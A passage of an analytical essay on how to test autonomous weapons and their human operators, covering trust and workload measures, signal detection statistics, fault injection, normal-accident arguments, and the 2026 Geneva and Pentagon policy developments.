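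Testers can also observe reliance directly by logging how often operators check the radar picture themselves, override the gun or leave it alone. The logs don't show why operators act as they do. An operator may skip a check because she trusts the gun or because she is dealing with three other alarms. Training in when to trust the gun would help only in the first case.

*CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test bed that tries to measure trust and reliability together. At each decision point, it scores the machine's trustworthiness, estimates how much the person trusts it, and calculates the gap. A large gap suggests that the person trusts the machine too much or too little. The researchers tested it with a chatbot and only 15 people, five in each of three scenarios. The participants could see the scores and warnings, which may have changed the trust being measured. The gap is also accurate only if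 the machine's score is, and nobody can accurately score a weapon in conditions its testers never tried.

An operator with too much to do will miss things that the display shows clearly. Researchers often ask people to rate their own workload, but someone can feel comfortable while missing half the events. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) therefore pairs the ratings with an objective task. Participants watched simulated drone swarms of varying size, identified the colour of any drone that disappeared, and rated their workload after each episode. They were members of the public, recruited online and trained with a five-minute video and a short tutorial. This is a cheap way to compare displays or swarm sizes, but it can't establish how many drones a trained soldier can supervise under fire.

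The Department of Defense manual also calls for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. Eye trackers and heart monitors collect data continuously without interrupting the mission, so testers can examine the seconds before a mistake. Eye tracking can show that an operator looked at the mode icon, but not that he understood it, and heart rate can rise from fear, heat or hard work. Green and colleagues report that eye and heart measures show promise for assessing situation awareness but need more research. They also warn that the equipment is often expensive and that the recordings are protected health information.

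### Timing the response

For an operator whose main job is to stop the weapon, the most relevant measure is the time between a fault and its correction. Suppose the airfield gun begins to track a friendly drone and will fire in ten seconds. The wrong label appears on the screen after one second, the operator looks at it after four, decides to act after seven and presses "hold fire" after eight. The gun stops half a second later, 1.5 seconds before it would have fired.

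Testers who record only the total of 8.5 seconds can't tell which part to improve. If most operators look too late, they may need a louder alert. If they look in time but do nothing, they probably don't understand the label. If they press the button and the gun keeps tracking, the fault is in the controls.

Average response times can hide the worst failures. Suppose 20 operators face this fault, 12 notice it and stop the gun after an average of six seconds, and eight never notice. The average looks safe against a limit of ten seconds, but it leaves out the eight operators who never noticed, because they have no response time. The gun fired in at least 40 per cent of the trials. Testers should report the share of faults that operators corrected before the deadline, and give the times separately.

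Operators can also respond quickly because they are indiscriminately cautious. An operator who presses "hold fire" whenever anything moves will respond quickly to every fault, but will also let attacking drones through.

### Two operators who both accept 180 cases

Suppose a targeting aid gives advice in 200 test cases and is right in 180. Operator A accepts 90 per cent of its advice regardless of whether it is right, and so accepts 18 of the 20 errors. Operator B rejects exactly the 20 errors. Both accept the advice 180 times, so testers can't distinguish them by acceptance rate.

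| | Correct advice accepted (of 180) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Cases decided correctly (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 162 | 18 | 180 | 164 |
| Operator B | 180 | 0 | 180 | 200 |

The aid alone would have been right 180 times, so adding operator A makes the result worse. A rejects 18 pieces of good advice and stops two errors.

Signal detection theory separates an operator's sensitivity from their bias, which the acceptance rate mixes together. Sensitivity is how well the operator distinguishes correct advice from wrong advice. Bias is the operator's tendency to accept or reject advice, whatever its quality. Researchers developed the theory in the 1950s, partly to analyse radar, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to people who receive advice from AI.

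The theory assumes that each piece of advice gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. Correct advice usually makes a better impression than wrong advice, but the two overlap. The operator accepts everything above some threshold. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, testers can calculate sensitivity (*d′*) and bias (*c*) from two proportions:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

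c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

*H* is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts, and *F* is the share of wrong advice accepted. The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. A negative *c* means the operator tends to accept advice.

For operator A, *H* and *F* are both 0.9. Sensitivity is 1.28 − 1.28, or zero, so A can't tell good advice from bad. Bias is −1.28, so A accepts advice readily. Operator B's perfect record would give an infinite sensitivity. The usual correction, which adds half a case to each outcome, reduces it to about 4.8.

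Most people fall between these extremes. Suppose operator C accepts 171 of the 180 correct recommendations and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, and so catches 12 errors. C accepts 179 recommendations in total, almost the same as A and B, but has a sensitivity of 1.9 and a bias of −0.7.

Separating sensitivity from bias also helps testers judge a remedy. Suppose C attends a lecture on automation bias and becomes more suspicious of all advice. Sensitivity stays at 1.9, but bias moves from −0.7 to zero. C now catches about 17 errors instead of 12, so the lecture would look like a success in a test that counted only caught errors. But C also rejects about 31 correct recommendations instead of 9. If a clearer display had instead raised C's sensitivity to 3, with bias also at zero, C would have caught about 19 errors and rejected only about 12 correct recommendations.

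*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a paper on the European Union's AI law, warns that measures against automation bias can lead people to discount good advice. It also argues that the law may give companies a reason to encourage this, because people who overcorrect for the bias may seem to serve oversight better than those who undercorrect. A weapons programme could have the same incentive if its reviewers asked only about unintended engagements.

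*Beyond AI advice* finds that a neutral bias works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and that accepting more advice helps when the AI is more accurate. That result treats all errors as equally serious, but shooting down a friendly aircraft and letting a missile hit a ship have different consequences, and a commander has to decide how to weigh them. Testers can tell the commander how many errors of each kind a given level of sensitivity allows.

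To apply the method to a gun that fires on its own, testers treat each engagement as advice and count an operator who does nothing as accepting it. They also have to include cases where the gun wrongly holds fire, and decide how long the operator has to respond before inaction counts as acceptance. For a decision aid, any final answer that matches the advice should count as acceptance. Kahn and colleagues counted only answers that people switched, so readers can't calculate the cadets' sensitivity from the published figures.

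### Making the test realistic

Test results can depend as much on who takes part as on which weapon is tested. The West Point cadets, for example, followed wrong advice far less often than members of the public did on the same task. Developers would probably do better still with a system they had built, and test pilots spend their careers looking for faults. Results from either group would be weak evidence of how an ordinary crew would perform.

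Typical operators include both novices and experts, who may fail in different ways. Green and colleagues explain that a novice must search for each piece of information, while an expert takes in a scene quickly but may overlook something that contradicts expectations. A test could include the two groups in the proportions found in real units. It could also give everyone only the manuals and training that those units will get, because testers who explain a confusing mode in person hide a fault in the manual.

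Volunteers can also be unrepresentative. Of 529 West Point cadets invited, 236 completed the survey, for a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of their course points. The others may have been less interested in AI or busier. Assigning whole crews from the duty roster would avoid some of this problem.

The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems also recommends measures that account for stress, workload and fatigue. An operator who stops the gun in six seconds on a quiet morning may need twelve at the end of a night watch. Testers can introduce some faults late in long shifts, add radio traffic and other duties, and keep the deadlines that operators would face in combat.

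Testers also have to deliberately inject faults, because a good weapon makes too few errors by itself. If it makes one error in every 1,000 engagements, a test would need about 20,000 engagements to produce 20 errors. The guidebook's section on failure path testing suggests creating conditions such as invalid inputs, slow or failed networks and software crashes, to see whether the system recovers and gives a suitable error message. With an operator present, testers can also find out whether the operator reads and understands the message.

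Some of the most useful injected faults would produce no message. Testers could change the firing mode during a power cut, freeze part of the display, or label a friendly drone as hostile. They should mix these faults with cases where the gun behaves oddly but correctly, such as abandoning a close target to engage a faster one. Without such cases, they can't measure how often operators stop a gun that is working correctly.

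Tests of weapons that are idle most of the time need long quiet periods. Operators' vigilance can fade within half an hour, so a test in which something happens every few minutes doesn't measure how well they would stay alert on a real watch. A more realistic design would put one fault at a random point in a four-hour watch and none in many other watches. This would take a lot of crew time, because 30 crews would spend a total of 120 hours producing 30 observations.

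A software update can make an old test result wrong even if the operators stay the same. An operator with 200 hours on a gun that restarts in permission mode may do worse than a newcomer after an update changes the restart mode. Testers should therefore include experienced crews when they repeat a test, and reuse the prediction questions that the update affects. Helmer and colleagues say that testing has to be repeated whenever a system's setting or use changes, possibly quickly and in the theatre of operations. A team could make this practical by keeping a set of recorded scenarios that a crew can complete in an hour.

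### Expecting a surprise

People who know they are in a test expect something to go wrong. They may watch a gun more closely in a two-hour trial than they would in the fifth month of a posting. Frequent faults add to this problem, because people become more watchful after seeing a machine fail. If a fault occurs in every tenth engagement, testers get plenty of data, but the data come from an operator who is unusually alert.

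Testers can reduce the effect by hiding a few faults in a long series of routine exercises. They might tell crews at the start of a month that some sessions will contain faults, without saying which or how many. These crews would still know more than crews in the field, so the measured rate of missed faults would probably be too low.

The safest way to preserve surprise is to give each crew only one fault, but this makes the sample very small. Helmer and colleagues say that testers might get tens of participants at best for most systems. If 30 crews each face one fault and all of them catch it, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the rate of missed faults is still about 10 per cent.

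Giving each of the 30 crews ten faults would produce 300 observations, but these would carry less information than observations from 300 separate crews, because an attentive crew tends to catch most of its faults and an inattentive one tends to miss several. If the correlation between results from the same crew is 0.2, the 300 observations carry about as much information as 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or 107, independent ones. After the first fault, the crews would also know what to expect.

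Even a fairly large experiment can leave a wide range of plausible error rates. The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is based on 20 such errors in 516 trials. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their estimated error rate in rounds with wrong advice runs from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent, so the upper limit is nearly three times the lower. For operator C in the example, who caught 12 of 20 errors, the interval for the share of errors caught runs from about 36 to 81 per cent.

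Simulation helps less with operators than with software, because a computer can run a drone's actual code 30,000 times but needs a model of how a tired sergeant would behave. Helmer and colleagues consider good models of human behaviour highly desirable, but say that no one can currently build validated ones. A simulated operator who always responds after five seconds may be useful for checking the gun's timing, but can't reveal a misunderstanding that nobody programmed into it.

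The Department of Defense guidebook says that models and measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are "not yet comprehensive or mature". It warns that reaction time and accuracy may not capture performance when several systems and people depend on one another. For instance, two operators might each respond quickly to their own gun while both assume that the other is dealing with an approaching drone. The guidebook adds that current methods assume fairly predictable human responses, which may not hold under stress.

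### Bringing operators in sooner

Tate and Sparrow argue that programmes will need representative operators "far earlier and more frequently" than they use them now. They give the example of early autopilots, where engineers found it fairly straightforward to build a machine that held an aircraft's heading and altitude, but much harder to work out how pilots and autopilots should share the flying without occasionally crashing. Dividing the work between person and machine was part of the design, so the design was incomplete if this was left until the end.

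Late testing also makes the findings harder to act on. If a test just before fielding shows that operators misread the firing mode, changing the display may mean rewriting software, manuals and training courses. Programme managers then have a strong reason to add a warning to the manual instead. Engineers could have tried three versions of the display in a week if they had found the problem two years earlier.

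Operators can take part in tests before the autonomy software exists. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person performs some of the machine's functions. *CRiDiT* used this method to intervene without participants' knowledge. A hidden tester could control a simulated airfield gun, following the planned rules, while operators try to predict what it will do. This can expose a confusing rule with little effort. It may also make the gun seem more sensible than it will be, because a person playing a machine tends to avoid absurd mistakes.

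A programme could use different tests as the design matures. Large online experiments could first eliminate poor displays. Crews in simulators could then face many faults so that testers can compare the remaining designs. Finally, fresh crews could each face one unexpected fault under realistic conditions. Only this last test would give a fair idea of how often a crew might miss a fault.

SAGAT and SPAM pose a problem in operational tests because their questions interrupt the realism those tests need. Green and colleagues suggest adding short separate tests, either in a simulator or in an excursion of less than a day, in which testers can pause the action and know exactly what is happening. They also propose using reports that soldiers already make to their commanders. Testers could count how many required facts an operator reported, how many were right and how long each took. They call this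 idea preliminary, and it would suit a surveillance drone operator better than a gun operator who reports very little.

Operators can become less typical the more often they take part in tests. A crew that tries every version of a gun for two years becomes expert in its faults. If a unit has 24 crews, testers could use a different six in each of four rounds, so that every crew is new to the test. Small specialist units may not have enough crews to do this.

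Data from fielded weapons can add to these small samples. Gaube and colleagues recommend a separate layer of oversight in which people such as developers look for patterns across many uses and change the system, the task or the organisation. They might find, for example, that crews at three airfields keep overriding a gun in rain. But a log of interventions contains only the faults somebody noticed. To find the others, reviewers would have to replay a sample of engagements in which the operator did nothing and check whether the gun had acted correctly.

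## Can passing tests justify putting an autonomous weapon into use?

A weapon can pass every test described so far and still contain undiscovered faults. Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Sceptics argue that testing can't settle this for complex autonomous weapons.

Their argument starts from *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which the sociologist Charles Perrow claimed that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, applied the idea to weapons. The argument has four premises:

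1. Complex, tightly coupled systems interact in ways that nobody foresees, and some of these interactions cause accidents.
2. Tests cover only some of the conditions in which this can happen.
3. An enemy will look for the conditions that the tests left out.
4. Copies of a weapon run the same software, so a fault in one is a fault in all of them, and it may cause many unintended engagements before anyone can stop it.

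If all four are true, a good test record does not show that a weapon is safe enough to use. Scharre does not reject autonomous weapons, but he concludes that only a very great military need can justify the risk, and that a person should approve each engagement wherever possible.

### Are serious accidents inevitable?

Perrow calls a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan, and tightly coupled if one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in.

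His main example is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1979, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, which blocked their water, and a repair tag hid the warning light from the operators. A pressure-release valve then opened as designed and stuck open, but its indicator wrongly showed it as closed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with some 2,000 alarms, needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

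Each failure was minor, and engineers could have prevented any of them. Perrow argued that nobody could have listed every combination of minor failures in advance.

Scharre writes that such accidents are inevitable over a long enough time. But this is true of anything with a constant chance of failure above zero, so their inevitability can't be a reason to reject a weapon. Most people would accept a fault that appeared once in 10,000 years of use. The more serious claim is that nobody can reliably estimate how often a complex system will fail.

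Scharre supports this claim with the example of the space shuttle. After the Challenger accident in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The fleet eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers were about right. The example supports Scharre only in part, because NASA's engineers had a good estimate and its managers believed a different one.

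The Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which Scharre presents as normal accidents, share this weakness as evidence. He concedes that two of the three failures behind the loss of the Tornado were preventable, and the Army already had test results showing that Patriot misclassified what it tracked. The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory better, because it depended on a false track and a firing procedure that units had just adopted.

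People who study high-reliability organisations reply that good management can keep accidents rare even in dangerous, complex work. These organisations train people thoroughly, assume that failure is always possible, and investigate near misses as well as accidents. The US Navy's submarine force is a strong example. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. After losing the Thresher in 1963, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme that controls submarines' design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 the Navy had lost one more submarine, which SUBSAFE had not certified. At the old rate, it would have lost about 13. General improvements in engineering probably explain part of the drop.

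Scharre doubts that armed forces could copy SUBSAFE for every autonomous weapon. Submariners are a small, specialised community, and even Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. The Navy can also inspect each of a few dozen submarines weld by weld, but an army can't inspect thousands of cheap drones that closely. An army could examine the drones' shared software with the same care, because it would need to do so only once per version.

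### Untested conditions and hostile ones

Scharre calculates that a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft could cause hundreds of such shootdowns in a major campaign, though officials might reasonably think it safe. The calculation uses the Defense Science Board's estimate that Patriot batteries had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft in 2003.

His result depends heavily on what counts as one chance to fail. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, two million independent chances would produce 200 shootdowns. But a radar observes the same aircraft many times during a flight, and those observations are not independent. If each of the campaign's 41,000 coalition flights counts as one chance, the expected number is about four. A failure rate means little unless testers specify whether it is per observation, per flight or per engagement.

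Under the 3/*n* rule, establishing even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. An armed force that can't run that many can restrict the weapon to conditions it has tested. It might approve the airfield gun for clear weather and light traffic, then add fog after trials in fog. This works only for conditions that someone has thought to list.

Hostile conditions are harder to exclude because an enemy chooses them. Scharre compares war with automated share trading, in which rival firms also hide their algorithms. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes. Investigators disagree about the causes, but trading algorithms at least made the fall worse, and US prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Stock exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast. Opposing armies have no outside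 body that can halt their weapons in this way, and Scharre fears a "flash war" in which those weapons escalate a conflict faster than people can respond.

Testers can hire people to attack the weapon, as the US manual requires, but these people will not think of every attack. The weapon's owner can also change the software often, so that an enemy's method of triggering a fault soon stops working. But each change weakens the evidence from earlier tests, so an army that updates its drones every week may make them harder to fool deliberately but also more likely to go into use with an accidental fault.

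### One fault in a thousand weapons

Scharre's most original argument is about the scale of a failure. He defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do before someone corrects it. This depends on its explosive power, range, how much ammunition it carries, how fast it fires, and how long people take to stop it.

He compares weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and crews fire it at a known or likely target. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had a seeker that mistook friendly radars for hostile ones, the Harpy would have over thirty times as long to find a wrong target. But either weapon can destroy only one target. A reusable autonomous drone with six missiles could make six mistakes on one flight, and fifty such drones could make 300 before any of them landed.

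Supporters of autonomous weapons answer that people make mistakes too, and that a machine need only make fewer. The comparison is fair, but average error rates don't show how many mistakes happen at once. Suppose 1,000 gunners each assess one friendly aircraft a night, and each wrongly fires once in 1,000 nights. If their mistakes are independent, they will shoot down one friendly aircraft a night on average, and the chance of ten or more in a single night is about one in nine million. Now suppose 1,000 automatic guns replace them and make mistakes only in a rare atmospheric condition, which occurs everywhere at once on one night in 10,000 and makes every gun fire wrongly. The guns average one mistake every ten nights, a tenth of the gunners' rate, but about once every 27 years they shoot down 1,000 friendly aircraft in one night.

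A government might still prefer the automatic guns because they would kill far fewer people over the years. Or it might reject them because one such night could start or lose a war. Test results can inform that choice, but they aren't enough to settle it.

The example exaggerates how independent people are of one another. Patriot crews had the same training, displays and habit of trusting the computer, so they were likely to make similar mistakes. Scharre is probably right that thousands of people would not make exactly the same error at the same moment, but the gap between people and machines is smaller than he implies.

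He also cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 correctly dismissed a computer's report of five American missiles, reasoning that a real attack would have involved many more. The crew of the Vincennes is a counterexample, because they shot down an airliner despite having accurate altitude data.

Buying weapons with different software would reduce the risk that they all fail together, but by less than if their failures were independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with 27 independently written versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have by chance, apparently because different programmers find the same problems difficult. One advantage of shared software is that a single correction can repair every copy, which is much faster than retraining a thousand gunners.

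### Limits that hold when predictions fail

An armed force can limit the harm a weapon could do without knowing how it might go wrong. Suppose each of the twenty patrol drones carries one round, has a battery that lasts 40 minutes, and must stay within an area of sea that the navy has closed to shipping. The navy then knows that the drones can fire at most twenty rounds, all within 40 minutes, even if it did not foresee the chase after the fishing boat.

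Some limits are more reliable than others. A drone can't fire ammunition it doesn't carry, but a boundary at sea may depend on satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam. A run-time monitor can enforce the boundary only if it has the drone's correct position. Limits on targets are weaker still if the software that recognises targets fails. A rule that the drones may attack only warships does not protect a fishing boat that they have classified as a warship. The exception is a target limit that comes from the sensor itself. A weapon that can home in only on radar signals may hit the wrong radar, but it will not pursue a person on foot.

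Limits also reduce a weapon's usefulness, and an enemy who discovers the boundary can wait outside it. Limiting harm does not make the remaining harm acceptable. Twenty rounds could still sink several fishing boats if the navy was wrong about who was in the area.

### Stopping the second mistake

Monitoring a weapon after fielding can reveal a fault too rare to show up in tests, but the harm done by then depends on how many copies are in use. Suppose 500 drones each attack a target every two hours, and a shared fault makes 2 per cent of attacks wrong. That is five wrong attacks an hour. If headquarters grounds the drones six hours after the third wrong attack, about 33 wrong attacks will have occurred. With only 20 drones in use, the total would be about four, although the third would take some 15 hours to occur instead of 36 minutes. Fielding a weapon in small numbers first therefore limits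 the harm from a fault even if nobody notices the fault any sooner.

A wrong attack may also go undiscovered, because a loitering munition destroys itself and perhaps its recordings, and friendly troops may never reach the place it hit. In the example, if headquarters learns of only one wrong attack in five, it will ground the 500 drones after about 45 wrong attacks instead of 33.

Monitoring, high-reliability management and human supervision all depend on people who understand the weapon. A crew can't report a near miss that it mistook for normal behaviour, and an operator who misreads the display can't prevent a wrong attack. At Three Mile Island, well-trained people were nominally in control and made some things worse. Limits on ammunition and endurance, by contrast, work even if the operator is not paying attention, although the commander who sets them must still know who is likely to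 be in the area.

Supervision can be useful even when the operator does not fully understand the weapon, because an operator who knows only that something has gone wrong can still stop the weapon from repeating the mistake. Scharre points out that the people involved in both Patriot shootdowns failed to prevent them but could stop the system afterwards. A fully automatic Patriot might have kept misidentifying aircraft like the Tornado.

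This protection disappears if the operator loses contact with the weapon. Designers then have to decide whether it may attack only targets that a person has already approved, may also defend itself, or may continue to choose new ones. Scharre calls these settings fail-safe, fail-dangerous and fail-deadly. Armed forces are most likely to want the fail-deadly setting where the enemy jams communications and nobody could intervene.

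### Prohibit, review or restrict

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. It bases this position on the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. If its effects are also unpredictable, that person has no sound basis for the judgements the law requires, and a senior review can't provide one because the reviewers don't know what the weapon will do either.

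The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on using autonomous weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects. The ban would still allow some emergent behaviour. For example, a commander may be unable to predict which drone in a swarm will find a missile launcher, yet know that the swarm will attack only launchers in a particular valley.

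It is hard to decide how predictable an autonomous weapon must be. Nobody can say exactly where an artillery shell will land, but gunners know how widely shells scatter and can keep them away from a village. A similar standard for autonomous weapons would require a known range of effects, and testers can't be confident of that range in conditions they have not tried. The ICRC asks for functions that are "adequately predictable and reliable" but, like a US manual, sets no pass mark.

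The United States relies on testing, senior review and existing law. The best argument for this approach is that the law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks with any technology, and a national policy can set detailed requirements and change them as the technology changes. A treaty might lock in a poor definition for decades. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with automated defences that can fire without waiting for permission, because salvos of missiles or rockets may arrive too fast for people to approve each shot. A badly worded ban could leave the crews who use these systems undefended, and an enemy might ignore the ban. Russia went further in the discussion recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, where its delegate said that such weapons could reduce the humanitarian harm of war.

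The US approach is only as good as its tests and reviews, and the exemptions, waivers and secrecy described earlier weaken the senior review. A government can also loosen its policy as quickly as it can tighten it.

A third approach is to limit how autonomous weapons are used. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the government experts discussing these weapons in Geneva, listed limits on types of target, duration, area and the number of engagements a weapon may carry out by itself. The ICRC wants states to go further and allow autonomous weapons to strike only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use. A weapon that still has the bus on its target list may strike it after the soldiers have gone.

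These limits protect people even when testers have missed something. Investigators could also judge some breaches from where and when a weapon struck, without seeing its software, which governments guard closely. Turkey, for example, told the experts that their report should not require states to share source code or training data, according to United Nations transcripts. But testing is still needed to establish that the weapon stays within the limits.

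Many of those who want limits also want prohibitions. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

### What Geneva decided

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. On 5 September 2026, its expert group finished three years of work on the elements of a possible agreement. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and reports that the United States and Russia favour national guidelines over binding international rules.

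The text on testing and predictability changed several times. The December 2025 draft said that states should make sure people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, partly through testing and evaluation that includes "realistic simulations". Stop Killer Robots cautioned against relying on such simulations and asked for wording on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. According to the ICRC, the draft contained all four by August 2026, along with testing in realistic and variable operational environments.

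Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version omits the four terms and references to design and development, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. It does not list testing among the deletions. The group's chair said the text still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. That presupposes some predictability, but a government could claim to understand a weapon without meeting a separate standard for predictability. Removing the references to design and development also weakens the text's support for early testing.

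The experts' definition is stricter than the American one in one respect. The chair recorded that the experts' definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The Pentagon classes some homing missiles as semi-autonomous because of how crews intend to use them.

The full conference met from 16 November until early on 21 November. Before it began, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for one year of treaty negotiations. By then 70 of the convention's parties, a majority, supported negotiations. The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that delegates settled on "develop" because some objected to "negotiate".

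The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, since the experts may recommend a binding protocol but any party can block one. Turkey had already said that references to human control and judgement in the September text create no new legal standard. The convention is therefore unlikely to produce binding rules on testing or predictability before late 2028, and states will have to rely mainly on national testing until then.

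### Fewer overseers and faster purchases

US weapons testing has lost some of its independent oversight. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He argued that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. The office wrote the December 2024 manual, approves test plans for major programmes and reports the results to Congress. The services run the tests, so the cuts mainly affect the people who check their work. That is worrying because the Patriot software update went forward even after its own test had found serious problems.

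Steckler (2026) makes a respectable case for moving faster in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, arguing that slow procedures and an entrenched culture are holding back useful autonomy, and that it may be too late to change them once a major war has begun. But Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise testing rather than drastically cut it, and to invest in test sites and in teams that attack its own systems. Soldiers are unlikely to use weapons they don't trust, so weak testing could endanger them and also slow adoption.

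Project Agincourt, which Hegseth set up on 30 September 2026, ties purchases to performance and is meant to lead to a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. In a letter of 19 October quoted by MeriTalk, the project's leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems to expand and which to cut. They promised not to declare systems ready "on paper", but gave no date in the letter for operational testing to begin.

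A further memo followed on 30 November. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports deadlines for the nomination of a commander, talks with Congress and guidance on careers in robotics. None of the deadlines she lists concerns testing. Directive 3000.09 still applies, but the project's leaders have not publicly explained how the project's competitions will fit with the tests the directive requires.

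A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own budget and authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review. One organisation could then buy, test and use a weapon. Soldiers' complaints would lead to repairs more directly, but the people who chose the weapon would also have a say in whether it passed. The House had not adopted the provision when the National Law Review described it.

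### Do troops find the faults sooner?

Early use by ordinary units gives a weapon far more hours of operation than a formal test can. If a fault appears in one mission in 1,000, sixty trials have about a 6 per cent chance of revealing it. A unit with 50 drones, each flying four missions a week, would complete 1,000 missions in five weeks and have a 63 per cent chance of seeing the fault. These missions would also involve typical operators, bad weather and damaged equipment, and the unit's complaints would reach the manufacturer while the design was still easy to change. In the Mojave, soldiers found within ten days that some drones overheated.

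Competitions are less reliable. If twenty companies enter equally good drones that each succeed in 80 per cent of engagements, and each drone gets ten attempts, there is about a 90 per cent chance that at least one will have a perfect record. The buyer may mistake that drone's luck for exceptional quality. A second trial of the winner alone would usually reveal the mistake. Competitions also reward whatever the judges score, so if they count hits per hour, a drone that chases fishing boats between attacks loses few points.

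Combat is the most realistic test, but it is a bad place to discover a fault because people may die before anyone recognises the problem, including civilians who had no part in the decision to use the weapon. Units under fire also have little time to preserve logs or reconstruct what an operator believed. They can more easily see whether a drone destroyed the tank in front of them than whether another drone hit a farmhouse 20 kilometres away, so the weapon will tend to look as if it performed better than it did. The enemy is also watching how the weapon behaves and may find a fault before its users do.

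Exercises avoid much of this harm, and so does carrying the weapon on real operations with its firing circuit disconnected. The software could record every target it would have attacked, and analysts could compare the list with what was there. A unit could gather thousands of hours of evidence this way before anyone allowed the weapon to fire. But it would learn less about the enemy, who has no reason to deceive a weapon that never shoots, and little about whether an operator would stop a real attack in time.
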